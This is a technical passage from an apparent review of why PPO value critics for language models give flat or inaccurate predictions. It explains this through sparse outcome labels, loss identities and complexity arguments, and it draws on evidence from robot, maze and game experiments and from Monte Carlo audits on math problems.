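If a prompt gets eight responses, the critic can learn the value of the bare prompt from eight outcomes, but the responses soon diverge. Suppose two responses that have matched so far pick the same next token 90% of the time. The chance that they still match after 50 tokens is about 0.5%. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so on average only 0.14 pairs still match at that point, and fewer than 0.001 after 100 tokens. Nearly every prefix beyond the opening phrases therefore occurs only once in the batch, and the policy has changed by the time the same prompt is used again.

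The label for such a prefix is a single draw, equal to 1 with probability $V(s_t)$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $V(s_t)(1-V(s_t))$. When the true value is 0.5, the label is always off by 0.5. When it is 0.9, the label is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the rest of the time. Distinguishing a prefix of value 0.5 from one of value 0.6, with a standard error of 0.05 on the difference, takes about 200 continuations from each. PPO supplies only one, so the critic has to pool outcomes from prefixes that it treats as similar.

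### Why more tokens don't mean more labels

A batch of 512 responses averaging 2,000 tokens gives the critic about a million training examples, but only 512 outcomes. A 0/1 outcome carries at most one bit of information, so the labels in the whole batch carry at most 512 bits.

Unequal response lengths reduce the effective number of outcomes further. Many implementations average the critic's loss over all tokens, which gives a response of 4,000 tokens eight times the weight of one with 500 tokens, although each has one outcome. In a batch of 512 responses split evenly between these two lengths, the outcomes are worth about as much as 319 equally weighted ones.

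A small calculation shows how little the extra tokens help. Take a recognizable kind of prefix whose true value is 0.5, and compare a critic that predicts 0.5 there with one that is too low by $\Delta$. If such prefixes make up a fraction $f$ of a response, the worse critic's loss on that response is higher by $f\Delta^2$ on average, but this difference varies with the outcome and has a standard deviation of $f\Delta$. Over $n$ independent responses, the ratio of the average difference to its standard error is

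$$\frac{f\Delta^2}{f\Delta/\sqrt{n}} = \Delta\sqrt{n}.$$

The fraction $f$ cancels because all the prefixes in a response share its outcome, whether they cover ten tokens or a thousand. For the average difference to reach twice its standard error, the critic needs $4/\Delta^2$ responses containing this kind of prefix. That is 25 responses for an error of 0.4 and 400 for an error of 0.1.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the critic already groups the right prefixes together. Two responses to the same problem may differ in hundreds of tokens, and their outcomes don't show which difference mattered. In the four-step example, the good second step and the serious mistake after it both get the label 0. The critic can learn that the second step was good only from other responses that contain a similar step without the later mistake.

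A critic can learn how hard a whole problem is much more easily than it can learn the effect of a single step. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A critic that learns to distinguish the two kinds, and predicts 0.8 or 0.2 throughout each response, lowers its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.16. If it also learns to track a change of 0.1 that lasts for a tenth of a response, its expected loss on that response falls by only another 0.001. A critic can therefore fit its data fairly well even if its predictions hardly change within a response.

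### The variance penalty

Li and colleagues point to a property of the squared error that seems to favour flat predictions directly. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and let $\bar v$ be the average of these predictions. If only the last token carries a reward and the critic trains on the observed outcome $R$, the error at each position splits into $(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$. Squaring this sum gives a cross term, $2(v_t-\bar v)(\bar v-R)$. Over the whole response the cross terms add up to zero, because the deviations from an average always do. What remains is

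$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The loss on one response is thus the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. For any given mean, the loss is lowest when the critic predicts the same value at every step.

In the failed four-step response, the exact values were 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. A critic that predicts these values has a loss of 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from the square of their mean (0.5) and 0.08 from their variance. A critic that predicts 0.5 at every step has a loss of only 0.25, so training penalizes the exact critic more on this response.

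Wang and colleagues also prove that, averaged over enough data, the squared error is smallest at the true values. This is an objection to the claim that the loss is biased toward flat predictions, because a loss with that bias should not have its minimum at values that vary.

Averaging over many responses resolves the conflict. In the two-token example, two equally likely options lead from a value of 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. The table gives the critic's expected loss over the positions before and after the choice if it predicts 0.5 before and $0.5+d$ or $0.5-d$ after.

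| d | Predictions after the choice | Error of the mean | Variance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 and −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The variance term counts 0.04 against the exact critic, which has $d=0.4$, but the critic gains 0.12 because its mean is higher in the responses that tend to succeed. Without the variance term, the best choice would be $d=0.8$, which gives impossible probabilities of 1.3 and −0.3. The variance term, which Li and colleagues call a penalty, therefore keeps the predictions at the right size.

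Training on one randomly chosen prefix from each response also shows this. A single prediction has no variance, so the penalty disappears, yet the loss averaged over the random choice is unchanged. The identity is correct, but it can't by itself explain why critics end up too flat. The explanation has to include finite data, limited capacity or how gradient descent proceeds.

The averaging in the table needs many responses that share a prefix, or that the critic treats as sharing one, and finite data may not include them. If every prefix occurs only once, a flexible enough critic would reach zero training loss by predicting 0 at every step of a failed response and 1 at every step of a correct one. PPO makes only one or two passes over each batch, so critics stop far short of this, but each update moves their predictions towards it.

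Limited capacity has a similar effect. When a critic can't distinguish two kinds of prefix, its best prediction for both is their average value. Suppose that among prefixes that look alike to the critic, nine in ten follow a valid step and have a value of 0.9, while the rest follow a subtle mistake and have a value of 0.1. The critic's best prediction is 0.82 for all of them, so its prediction barely changes when the mistake occurs.

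### Neighbouring prefixes give similar gradients

Two neighbouring prefixes of a 2,000-token response differ by one token, so the critic reads almost the same text at both. Li and colleagues examined what this does to training. The critic's last layer multiplies the network's internal state $h_t$, a long vector of numbers, by a weight vector $w$ to get the prediction $v_t$. For the squared error, position $t$ contributes the gradient

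$$\nabla_w (v_t-R)^2 = 2(v_t-R)\,h_t.$$

If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the factor $v_t-R$ is positive at every position of a failed response and negative at every position of a successful one. Two positions of the same response with similar internal states therefore change the weights in nearly the same direction.

In a PPO run with Alibaba's open 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from different positions in a response stayed closely aligned throughout training. For gradients taken across the whole critic, not only its last layer, the similarity declined with the distance between positions. They also estimated that the internal states within a response varied appreciably in a median of 4.3 effective dimensions, for responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

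When the gradients at two positions are similar, the critic corrects an error in the difference between its predictions much more slowly than an error common to both. Suppose that the internal states at the two positions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. If only the last layer trains, by plain gradient descent, the common error shrinks 199 times as fast as the error in the difference. The critic would quickly learn whether the response tends to succeed overall, but only very slowly that success became less likely between the two positions. Li and colleagues derive the general condition that correcting errors within a response requires gradients that differ between its positions, because whatever the gradients have in common cancels out.

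The factor of 199 does not carry over to a real critic, because the rest of the network can learn to make the internal states more distinct, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients. Neighbouring prefixes usually should have similar values, since most tokens hardly change the chance of success. Similarity does harm at the few positions where the value jumps.

It is also unclear how much of the gradients' similarity comes from the overlapping text. The policy reads the same prefixes with the same kind of network, yet it predicts very different next tokens at neighbouring positions. Li and colleagues plot the internal states of both networks for one response. The critic's states occupy a compact region and have to be magnified twice as much as the policy's. A plausible reason is that the policy's original training supplied a different target at every position, whereas the critic's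 labels are the same throughout a response, so its training does little to separate the positions. If so, the shared labels partly cause the similar gradients, which then make the labels' effect worse. This is the reasoning behind training the critic at only a few well-separated positions, a repair that a later section examines.

### A policy that keeps changing

The true values depend on the policy, so they also change while the critic is learning them. Suppose training steadily raises the success rate at one kind of prefix from 0.3 to 0.5 over 100 iterations. A critic that averages the outcomes from all 100 iterations predicts 0.4, which is 0.1 too low by the end. Averaging over the last ten iterations nearly removes this error, but it uses only a tenth of the outcomes, so the noise is about three times as large.

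However, a changing policy can't be the main cause of flat or misdirected predictions, because critics have the same trouble when the policy is fixed. Wang and colleagues froze a policy built on Qwen3-8B-Base, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model above, and trained critics on its answers to mathematics problems. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between successive points in a response. For a standard critic, they did so 50.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 51.8%), which is no better than chance. Counting only changes larger than one standard error of the Monte Carlo estimates raised the figure to 51.2%. Noise in those estimates pulls any critic's score towards 50%, but it seems unlikely that noise alone would bring the score of a usually correct critic this close to 50%.

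The same experiment tested whether the squared error causes the problem. A critic trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, agreed with the Monte Carlo direction 50.7% of the time. This fits the argument above, which applies to any convex loss, including cross-entropy. Because every step in a response has the same label, flattening the predictions to their average can't raise the loss on that response.

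### Poor starting points and self-generated targets

The critic usually starts from a reward model or with a random output layer, and neither is a good starting point. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so its output halfway through a response may not predict how that response will end. Its scores may also be on a different scale from the expected reward. A random output layer hasn't been trained to predict reward at all. Either way, the first policy updates rely on credit estimates from a critic that has been trained on few outcomes or none.

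Developers can reduce this problem by training the critic alone before the policy starts to change. Li and colleagues did this for 20 batches of 512 responses each, or about 10,000 outcomes. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adopted a recipe with the same kind of pretraining and found that it wasn't enough for the critic to learn values well. So a bad start can explain early errors, but it is unlikely to explain errors that persist after pretraining.

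Errors can also persist if the critic trains on its own predictions, as it does when the target is its earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage. With a reward only at the end and $n$ prefixes still to come, this target equals

$$\hat G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{n}\lambda^{m-1}\hat V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+m}) + \lambda^{n} R,$$

where $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic before the update. At $\lambda=1$ the sum vanishes and the target is simply the outcome. At $\lambda=0.95$, the outcome makes up only 0.6% of the target for a prefix with 100 others after it.

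A critic that predicts the same value everywhere is then trained mostly toward its own predictions. If it predicts 0.5 everywhere and the response fails, the target at that prefix is 0.497, so the critic learns almost nothing about that prefix from the failure. The outcome affects the targets of earlier prefixes only gradually, as the predictions at later prefixes improve over many iterations. But these targets are much less noisy than a single outcome.

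Li, Wang, Shan and their colleagues all used $\lambda=1$, so their critics trained on real outcomes rather than on the critics' own estimates. Training on those estimates therefore can't explain the weak results above, though with a lower $\lambda$ it could add to the other problems.

### Can a single pass compute a value?

Shan and colleagues argue that a standard critic is also limited in what it can represent, however good its data. The critic processes each prefix in one pass through a fixed number of layers, but the policy may still have thousands of tokens of reasoning to write, each building on the ones before. Predicting the outcome of that reasoning may require more sequential steps than one pass contains.

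The argument combines two theorems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed a task in which acting well is easy but predicting the result is hard. The state contains a circuit of logic gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT from the outputs of earlier gates or supplies a fixed 0 or 1. At each step the agent picks a gate to evaluate, and it earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy picks gates whose inputs are already known. But knowing the value at the start, before any gate has an output, requires knowing what the whole circuit will output.

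Working this out is a *P-complete* problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and researchers widely believe that doing many steps at once can't make solving them much faster, because some chains of gates have to be worked through in order.

The other theorem concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if each gate can count how many of its inputs are on. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰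 is smaller than P. If it is, no critic of this kind can give the correct starting value for every circuit in Feng and Zhong's task, however it is trained.

Both theorems concern the worst case, so it is doubtful how much they imply about critics in PPO. A critic fails by their standard if it is wrong on even a few inputs, whereas PPO needs predictions that are accurate on average over the prefixes that occur in training. The circuits are also artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary mathematics problems contain anything equally hard. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result holds only for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may solve short instances easily. The result also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, so it applies to a standard critic but not to a policy that writes out its reasoning.

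Both theorems require exact answers, but values in the circuit task are either 0 or 1, so predictions within 0.5 of the truth on every input would also reveal the exact answers. Large errors on some circuits are therefore unavoidable if TC⁰ is smaller than P, though the theorems don't show how common such circuits are.

Feng and Zhong's hardness result applies to the value at the start of the task. They note, for a related construction, that values can't be hard at every step, since at the last step the value is just the reward. Something similar should hold for text, because near the end of a response most of the reasoning is already written and the critic has little left to predict. The result is therefore a better reason to expect errors early in a response than to expect the critic to miss a mistake the policy has just written.

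If the obstacle is the lack of sequential computation, larger critics should do hardly better than small ones. Shan and colleagues tested this by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. To measure the error, they sampled 16 continuations from each of 14,190 prefixes, which came from 1,024 problems. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training for every critic size and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The average errors were very similar across sizes, but the error varied sharply from seed to seed.

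The similar averages fit the expressiveness argument, but they fit a shortage of labels equally well, because a larger critic gets no more outcomes per prefix than a small one. The variation between seeds suggests problems with data or optimization, because a limit on what a network can represent is the same for every seed, and critics that had all reached it should have had similar errors. But critics that write out their reasoning before predicting reached lower errors in the same test without training for more steps, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation either.

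## Tests in small environments where values can be computed

Estimating a single value in a language model requires sampling many continuations, but simulated robots, mazes and simple games take much less computation to run. Researchers can find the exact values in the smallest of these environments by solving a set of equations, and can approximate them closely in others with millions of samples.

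### Simulated robots

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent controlled a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a humanoid. The policy and the critic each had two hidden layers of 64 units, and each training iteration used 2,048 steps of experience. The discount factor was 0.99 and $\lambda$ was 0.95.

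The critic's training target was its own earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage. On steps held out from training, its predictions were close to this target but about 50% off the true value. A critic can closely match this target and still be wrong about the total reward because the target consists largely of the critic's own predictions. With these settings, those predictions would make up 83% of the target if every step earned the same reward and the episode never ended.

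The critic's error against the returns was small on the steps it had trained on. The larger error on held-out steps suggests overfitting, which is plausible because the critic made ten passes over each batch. However, the return from a given state varies between episodes. If Ilyas and colleagues used one return per state, even an exact critic would have shown some error, so part of the 50% may be noise.

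They also tested how much the critic reduced noise in the gradient estimates. They fitted a near-true value function to 5 million steps from the current policy, about 2,400 times the data in one iteration. They estimated the gradient repeatedly with this function as the baseline, with the ordinary critic and with no baseline, and measured the cosine similarity between estimates, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The estimates agreed much better with the near-true baseline than with the critic. The critic improved on having no baseline, but the improvement looked small at the 2,048 steps used in one iteration.

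Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Ilyas and colleagues did not explain why such a small reduction in noise should matter so much, and asked whether the critic also helps in other ways. One possible explanation is that when $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions also stand in for distant rewards. An agent that uses plain returns loses these predictions as well as the baseline.

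To judge the gradients themselves, they compared ordinary estimates with a reference gradient computed from 10 million steps. At 2,048 steps the similarity was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower for the humanoid than for the two simpler bodies, and it declined as training progressed.

The agents kept improving despite these poor gradients, perhaps partly because the errors average out over many updates. If each estimate has a similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates has a similarity of about 0.7. The policy changes during those 100 updates, so averaging works only if the true gradient changes slowly.

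A better critic wouldn't have fixed every problem. Late in the humanoid's training, PPO's steps often lowered the true reward even when Ilyas and colleagues computed them from far more data. This suggests that PPO's clipped objective, or how PPO optimizes it, was at fault as well as noisy estimates.

### Is the right sign enough?

Hu, Pi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications*, offered another explanation of why PPO works with inaccurate critics. They started from a known formula for the difference in expected return between a new policy $\pi$ and an old policy $\mu$:

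$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\mu)=\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)\big]A^\mu(s,a).$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return, $\rho^\pi(s)$ measures how often the new policy visits state $s$, and $A^\mu$ is the old policy's advantage. Every term is at least zero if the new policy never lowers the probability of an action with a positive advantage and never raises the probability of an action with a negative advantage. The new policy is then at least as good as the old one, so the critic's advantage estimates only need to have the correct signs.

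The condition has to hold for every action in every state, which is hard to achieve when one network sets all the probabilities. An update that helps in one state may do harm in another, and whether it helps overall then depends on the sizes of the advantages. Hu, Pi and colleagues acknowledge this and only conjecture that the sign condition is enough in practice.

A critic with a large error can also get the sign of an advantage wrong, because an advantage is often a small difference between two large values. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and raises the true value from 100 to 101. If the critic is 50% too low in both states, it predicts 50 and 50.5, and the advantage still has the right sign. But if it is 50% too low in the first state and 52% too low in the second, it predicts 50 and about 48.5, which makes the advantage negative. The average value error is about 50% in both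 cases, so it doesn't show whether the sign is right.

### Improving the critic in the same kind of task

*Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) tested whether making the critic more accurate improves PPO on five MuJoCo tasks. At regular intervals, the method makes several copies of the critic and adds random noise to their weights, small for half of the copies and large for the rest. It then measures each copy's squared error on recent experience and keeps the critic with the lowest error. The search needs no additional experience from the environment.

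Every 100,000 steps, they compared the critics' predictions with the returns from 1,000 complete episodes. The critics chosen by the search consistently had lower errors than ordinary PPO critics. In the hopper task, they also took 30 gradient estimates at two points in training. At the usual batch size of 2,048 steps, the average similarity between estimates was about 0.1 higher with the search, a statistically significant difference at both points (95% and 99.9% confidence).

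Marchesini and Amato take this as evidence that the estimates were closer to the true gradient. It's weaker evidence than a comparison with a reference gradient, because estimates that share a bias can agree with each other and all be wrong.

The table gives the final returns, with standard deviations over 25 runs. The last column gives the reduction in steps needed to reach ordinary PPO's best performance.

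| Task | PPO | PPO with search | Increase in return | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,287 ± 805 | 2,878 ± 695 | 26% | 48.5% |
| Walker | 2,384 ± 1,074 | 2,905 ± 932 | 22% | 12.4% |
| Swimmer | 80 ± 26 | 86 ± 22 | 8% | 38.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,560 ± 767 | 3,471 ± 252 | 36% | 38.8% |
| Ant | 4,333 ± 677 | 5,403 ± 120 | 25% | 27.1% |

The average increase across the tasks is 23%. The paper gives 26%, which is closer to the increase in the summed returns. With 25 runs per method, the gains for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant are much larger than the noise. The gain for Walker is less than two standard errors, and the gain for Swimmer is less than one.

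The search changes only the critic, so any benefit must come through it. The most likely reason is that the critic became more accurate, but the random changes might also have helped by varying the policy's updates. When Marchesini and Amato gradually reduced the noise to zero during training, final performance was lower than with constant noise. They attribute this to the critic missing further improvements, but it could also be because the policy's updates varied less.

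*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a plain policy gradient matches or beats PPO on standard continuous-control tasks if the critic gets more updates per iteration. This suggests that better value estimates explain some of the performance usually credited to PPO's objective. The extra updates may not suit language models, where repeated passes over a batch could make the critic memorize outcomes sampled only once.

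### A maze with exact values

Robot tasks have too many possible states to compute all the values, but a small maze has few enough. For example, a corridor might have a hole at the left end, a goal at the right end and three cells in between. The policy moves left or right with equal probability, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Each cell's value is the average of its two neighbours' values, with 0 for the hole and 1 for the goal. Solving the three equations gives values of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The same method works for a larger maze, with one equation for each cell.

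FrozenLake is a standard small test environment in which an agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal while avoiding holes. Li and colleagues used a version with random movement to look for value flattening outside language models. An episode earned 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it fell into a hole or took 8,192 steps, so the value of a cell was the probability of reaching the goal from there. They made the grid larger while keeping the training setup fixed.

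As the maze grew, the critic's predictions differed less between nearby cells and agreed less well with the true values. An agent can return to the same cell many times, and a cell doesn't contain the moves that led to it. So predictions can flatten even when states recur and neighbouring states don't share a long text.

It's harder to say why the size of the maze matters, since enlarging it changes several things at once. A maze twice as wide has four times as many cells, so with the same amount of experience, each cell is visited a quarter as often on average. The goal is also farther away, which may make successful episodes rarer. The result could therefore be due more to having less data per cell than to anything specific to large state spaces. Training on the larger mazes until each cell had been visited as often as in the smaller ones would help separate these explanations.

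In an extreme case, the agent never succeeds and the critic has nothing to learn. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a continuous version of FrozenLake on a 36-by-36 grid, where nearly a third of the cells are holes and the only route to the goal is 123 cells long. PPO trained for 20 million steps in each of five runs and never reached the goal. The policy's true value is practically zero everywhere, so a flat critic is correct. PPO fails here because it never finds a reward, so a better critic wouldn't help.

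### Looking inside a critic

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead examined what a critic responds to, using a PPO agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent had to avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's prediction was roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for time. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

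Hilton and colleagues looked for errors by finding unusually large positive or negative advantages, which can mean either that something unexpected happened or that the critic was wrong. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each feature the network detects contributes to its output. In one frame, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another, the prediction fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

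Both errors lasted a single frame and did not affect the agent's behaviour. Such an error would also do little damage in training, as the formula for GAE shows. Suppose the true value stays at 94% while the prediction drops to 85% for one frame. With the game's settings ($\lambda=0.95$ and a discount factor of 0.999), the action before the drop gets an advantage about 0.005 too low, because the later recovery almost cancels the fall. The action taken during the drop gets an advantage 0.09 too high, but this is a baseline error, so it does not change the expected gradient.

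Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation of the network by editing its weights. Removing the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, measured on 10,000 levels, and hardly changed other failures. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, the share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. These tests confirm that the feature mattered to the agent's play, but they don't measure the critic's accuracy. Hilton and colleagues identified the two errors from what was on the screen, without computing the true values.

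The number of training levels also affected what the critic learned. When the agent trained on only 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that the network had memorized how long each one would take. The agent completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. With 100,000 training levels, it completed over 99% of new ones. A critic can therefore predict value well on familiar levels without learning what makes success likely.

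### How far the results apply to language models

The 50% error from the robot tasks has no direct equivalent when the value is a probability. Predicting 0.03 instead of 0.02 and predicting 0.9 instead of 0.6 are both relative errors of 50%, but the second distorts the credit thirty times as much.

The robot and maze agents began with random networks, so their critics had to learn to represent the states while also learning to predict reward. A language model often solves some of its training problems before reinforcement learning begins, and its critic usually starts from a network that already represents much about the text, which should make mistakes easier to recognize. But a robot passes through many similar positions and a maze agent returns to the same cells, while a long prefix almost never recurs. These differences have opposite effects on the critic's error, and experiments on robots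 and mazes can't show which effect is larger.

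## Sampling audits of critics in language models

Researchers can audit a language model's critic by comparing its predictions with Monte Carlo estimates. To get each estimate, they stop a response at a chosen point, sample many continuations from that prefix, and average the rewards.

Such references can show where a solution goes wrong, as in an example from Kazemnejad and colleagues. A problem gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. Solving it requires finding the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. The policy set $x=4$ instead, and its estimated chance of success fell by about 0.6 at that step. An accurate critic's prediction would fall by a similar amount at the same step.

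Nearly all the compute in an audit goes to generating continuations. Wang and colleagues audited 512 responses at each of five stages of a PPO run, sampling 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response. That comes to 1,152 continuations per response, or almost 590,000 per stage.

The table gives the designs of four audits. All of them used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

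| Audit | Policy | Training problems | Points in each response | Continuations per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH | Every reasoning step | 256 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-Math-17k | 19, from 5% to 95% of its length | 128 to 256 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Polaris | 9, from 10% to 90% of its length | 128 |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepScaleR | Segment boundaries, about 120 tokens apart | 16 |

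Li and colleagues audited 64 responses. They began with 128 continuations at each point and added batches of 64 until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 on average to either side, or until they reached 256. The reference values in all four audits are also estimates, and the next section examines their errors.

### How far the predictions are from the values

Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65% during training. The average of nine continuations, which their training method uses in place of a critic, was correct 70% to 90% of the time.

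Both figures depend heavily on easy cases. Nine continuations can only average to a multiple of 1/9, so at a true value of 0.5 the nearest possible results are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as wrong. The nine-sample average can score 70% or more only if most prefixes have values close to 0 or 1, where nearly all continuations agree. Even at its best, the critic was wrong on about a third of these mostly easy prefixes. It often made large errors, predicting high values for prefixes from which almost no continuation succeeded and low values for prefixes from which nearly all did.

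Shan and colleagues trained a critic about the same size as the policy on roughly 200,000 responses from the frozen policy, then tested it on new problems from the same collection. Its mean squared error was 0.067, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.26. Sampling noise in the reference accounts for at most 0.016 of the 0.067.

The effect of an error this size depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, it mainly adds noise. At a prefix with an even chance of success, it would raise the average squared credit from 0.25 to about 0.32, a moderate increase. With a low $\lambda$, the credit for a step is mostly the difference between two predictions. Most steps in the MATH responses changed the value little or not at all, so errors of 0.26 would obscure the true differences unless the two errors were nearly equal and cancelled.

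The same critic had a mean squared error of 0.131 on MATH500 and 0.052 on the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME error could be lower even if the critic was no better at telling good responses from bad, because Qwen3-8B-Base solves only about 7% of those problems. Predicting 0.07 for every prefix would give an error of at most about 0.07. The error on MATH500 may be larger because the critic was trained on harder problems and underestimated the chance of success on easy ones.

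As an earlier section described, larger critics did not help, with similar average errors from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues' tuning weakens this result a little. They searched five learning rates and two training lengths, and for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter critics they chose the lowest rate and the longer training, both at the edge of the range searched. A wider search might have found better settings for the large critics and revealed some benefit from size.

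### Why the error grows along the response

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's error grew as the response went on, while the error of the nine-sample average shrank. They suggest that the critic partly memorizes the beginnings of responses, which resemble one another, and generalizes poorly to the more varied later steps.

The pattern runs against the argument from complexity theory in an earlier section, which gives more reason to expect errors near the start.

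Flat predictions would make the error grow over the course of a response even without memorization. Suppose a problem has a value of 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout every response to it. The critic is right at the start. Near the end, most responses have either reached the correct answer or made a mistake they won't recover from, so the true value is usually close to 0 or 1 and the error is close to 0.5. Under this explanation, the error grows because the true values spread out, even though the critic has learned no less about late prefixes than about early ones.

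Wang and colleagues found something similar on AIME responses. PPO's critic had a larger error than their modified critic at every position, and even the modified critic's error grew towards the end of the responses.

### Whether predictions change when the value does

A critic can have a large error at every prefix and still assign useful credit if its predictions rise and fall in the right places. In one response that Wang and colleagues present, the policy correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then gave $x=0$ as the only solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992 across that step, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

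They chose this response as an illustration, and Li and colleagues chose their example curves because they had large changes in value. Such examples show that critics can miss a decisive mistake, but not how often they do.

Li and colleagues therefore also compared changes between neighbouring points. The Monte Carlo changes covered a wide range, while the critic's changes clustered near zero and sometimes had the opposite sign. Some of this difference is expected. Sampling noise makes the Monte Carlo values vary more than the true ones, and a critic with imperfect information should make cautious predictions because those have the lowest squared error. A well-trained critic might thus predict a fall of 0.1 where the true fall is 0.5, but in such cases it should still predict a fall more often than a rise.

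Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's prediction and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points, regardless of how far each moved. They had 4,096 pairs of points at each of the five stages and left out pairs with no measured change. Agreement was 50.34% after 100 policy updates, about the level expected by chance, and 45.91% after 500.

The fall may not mean the critic lost knowledge during training, because the test changed along with the policy. At each stage, the current policy wrote new responses to the same 64 problems. The number of pairs with a measured change dropped from 2,765 to 1,991, so the later score comes from a smaller and perhaps quite different set of steps.

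A score below 50% is also surprising. A critic with no information about the steps should score about 50%, and with 1,991 independent pairs, its score would be within 2.2 points of that 95% of the time. Pairs from the same response aren't independent, so the real margin is wider, but 45.91% still seems too low to be due to chance alone.

One possible cause is a steady drift in the predictions. The true value stays the same on average from one point to the next, but it can rise more often than it falls, or the reverse. At a value of 0.9, for example, the value might rise to 1 in nine responses out of ten and drop to 0 in the tenth. A critic whose predictions sink slightly as a response gets longer would then get the direction wrong nine times in ten. As the policy improves, more prefixes have high values, so the same drift would lower the score further.

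The measure counts every change equally, whatever its size. In the same example, a critic that always predicted a small rise at such prefixes would score 90% without detecting any mistakes. Agreement on direction is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of credit assignment, and weighting each change by its size would make the measure more informative.

In a separate test, partly reported in an earlier section, Wang and colleagues froze the policy. The table gives the full results for the critics' agreement with Monte Carlo on the direction of change, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column counts only changes larger than one standard error of the Monte Carlo difference.

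| Critic | All measured changes | Clearer changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% (49.2–51.8) | 51.2% (49.6–52.7) |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% (49.3–52.1) | 51.1% (49.5–52.7) |
| Modified to add up changes, cross-entropy | 52.7% (51.7–53.8) | 53.9% (52.6–55.3) |

A rough calculation supports the earlier judgement that noise in the references alone is unlikely to explain the standard critic's score. Suppose the Monte Carlo direction was wrong in 15% of the clearer cases, independently of the critic's errors. A critic that agreed with it 51.2% of the time would then agree with the true direction 51.7% of the time.

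The modified critic, a repair discussed in a later section, scored above chance in both columns, so the references must contain a signal that a critic can learn from final outcomes. But the modified critic still got the direction wrong in 46% of the clearer cases, so it detected only a small part of what happens within a response.

### Choosing between possible next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. The nine-sample average was usually highest for the best step, so the candidates differed enough for a modest amount of sampling to tell them apart.

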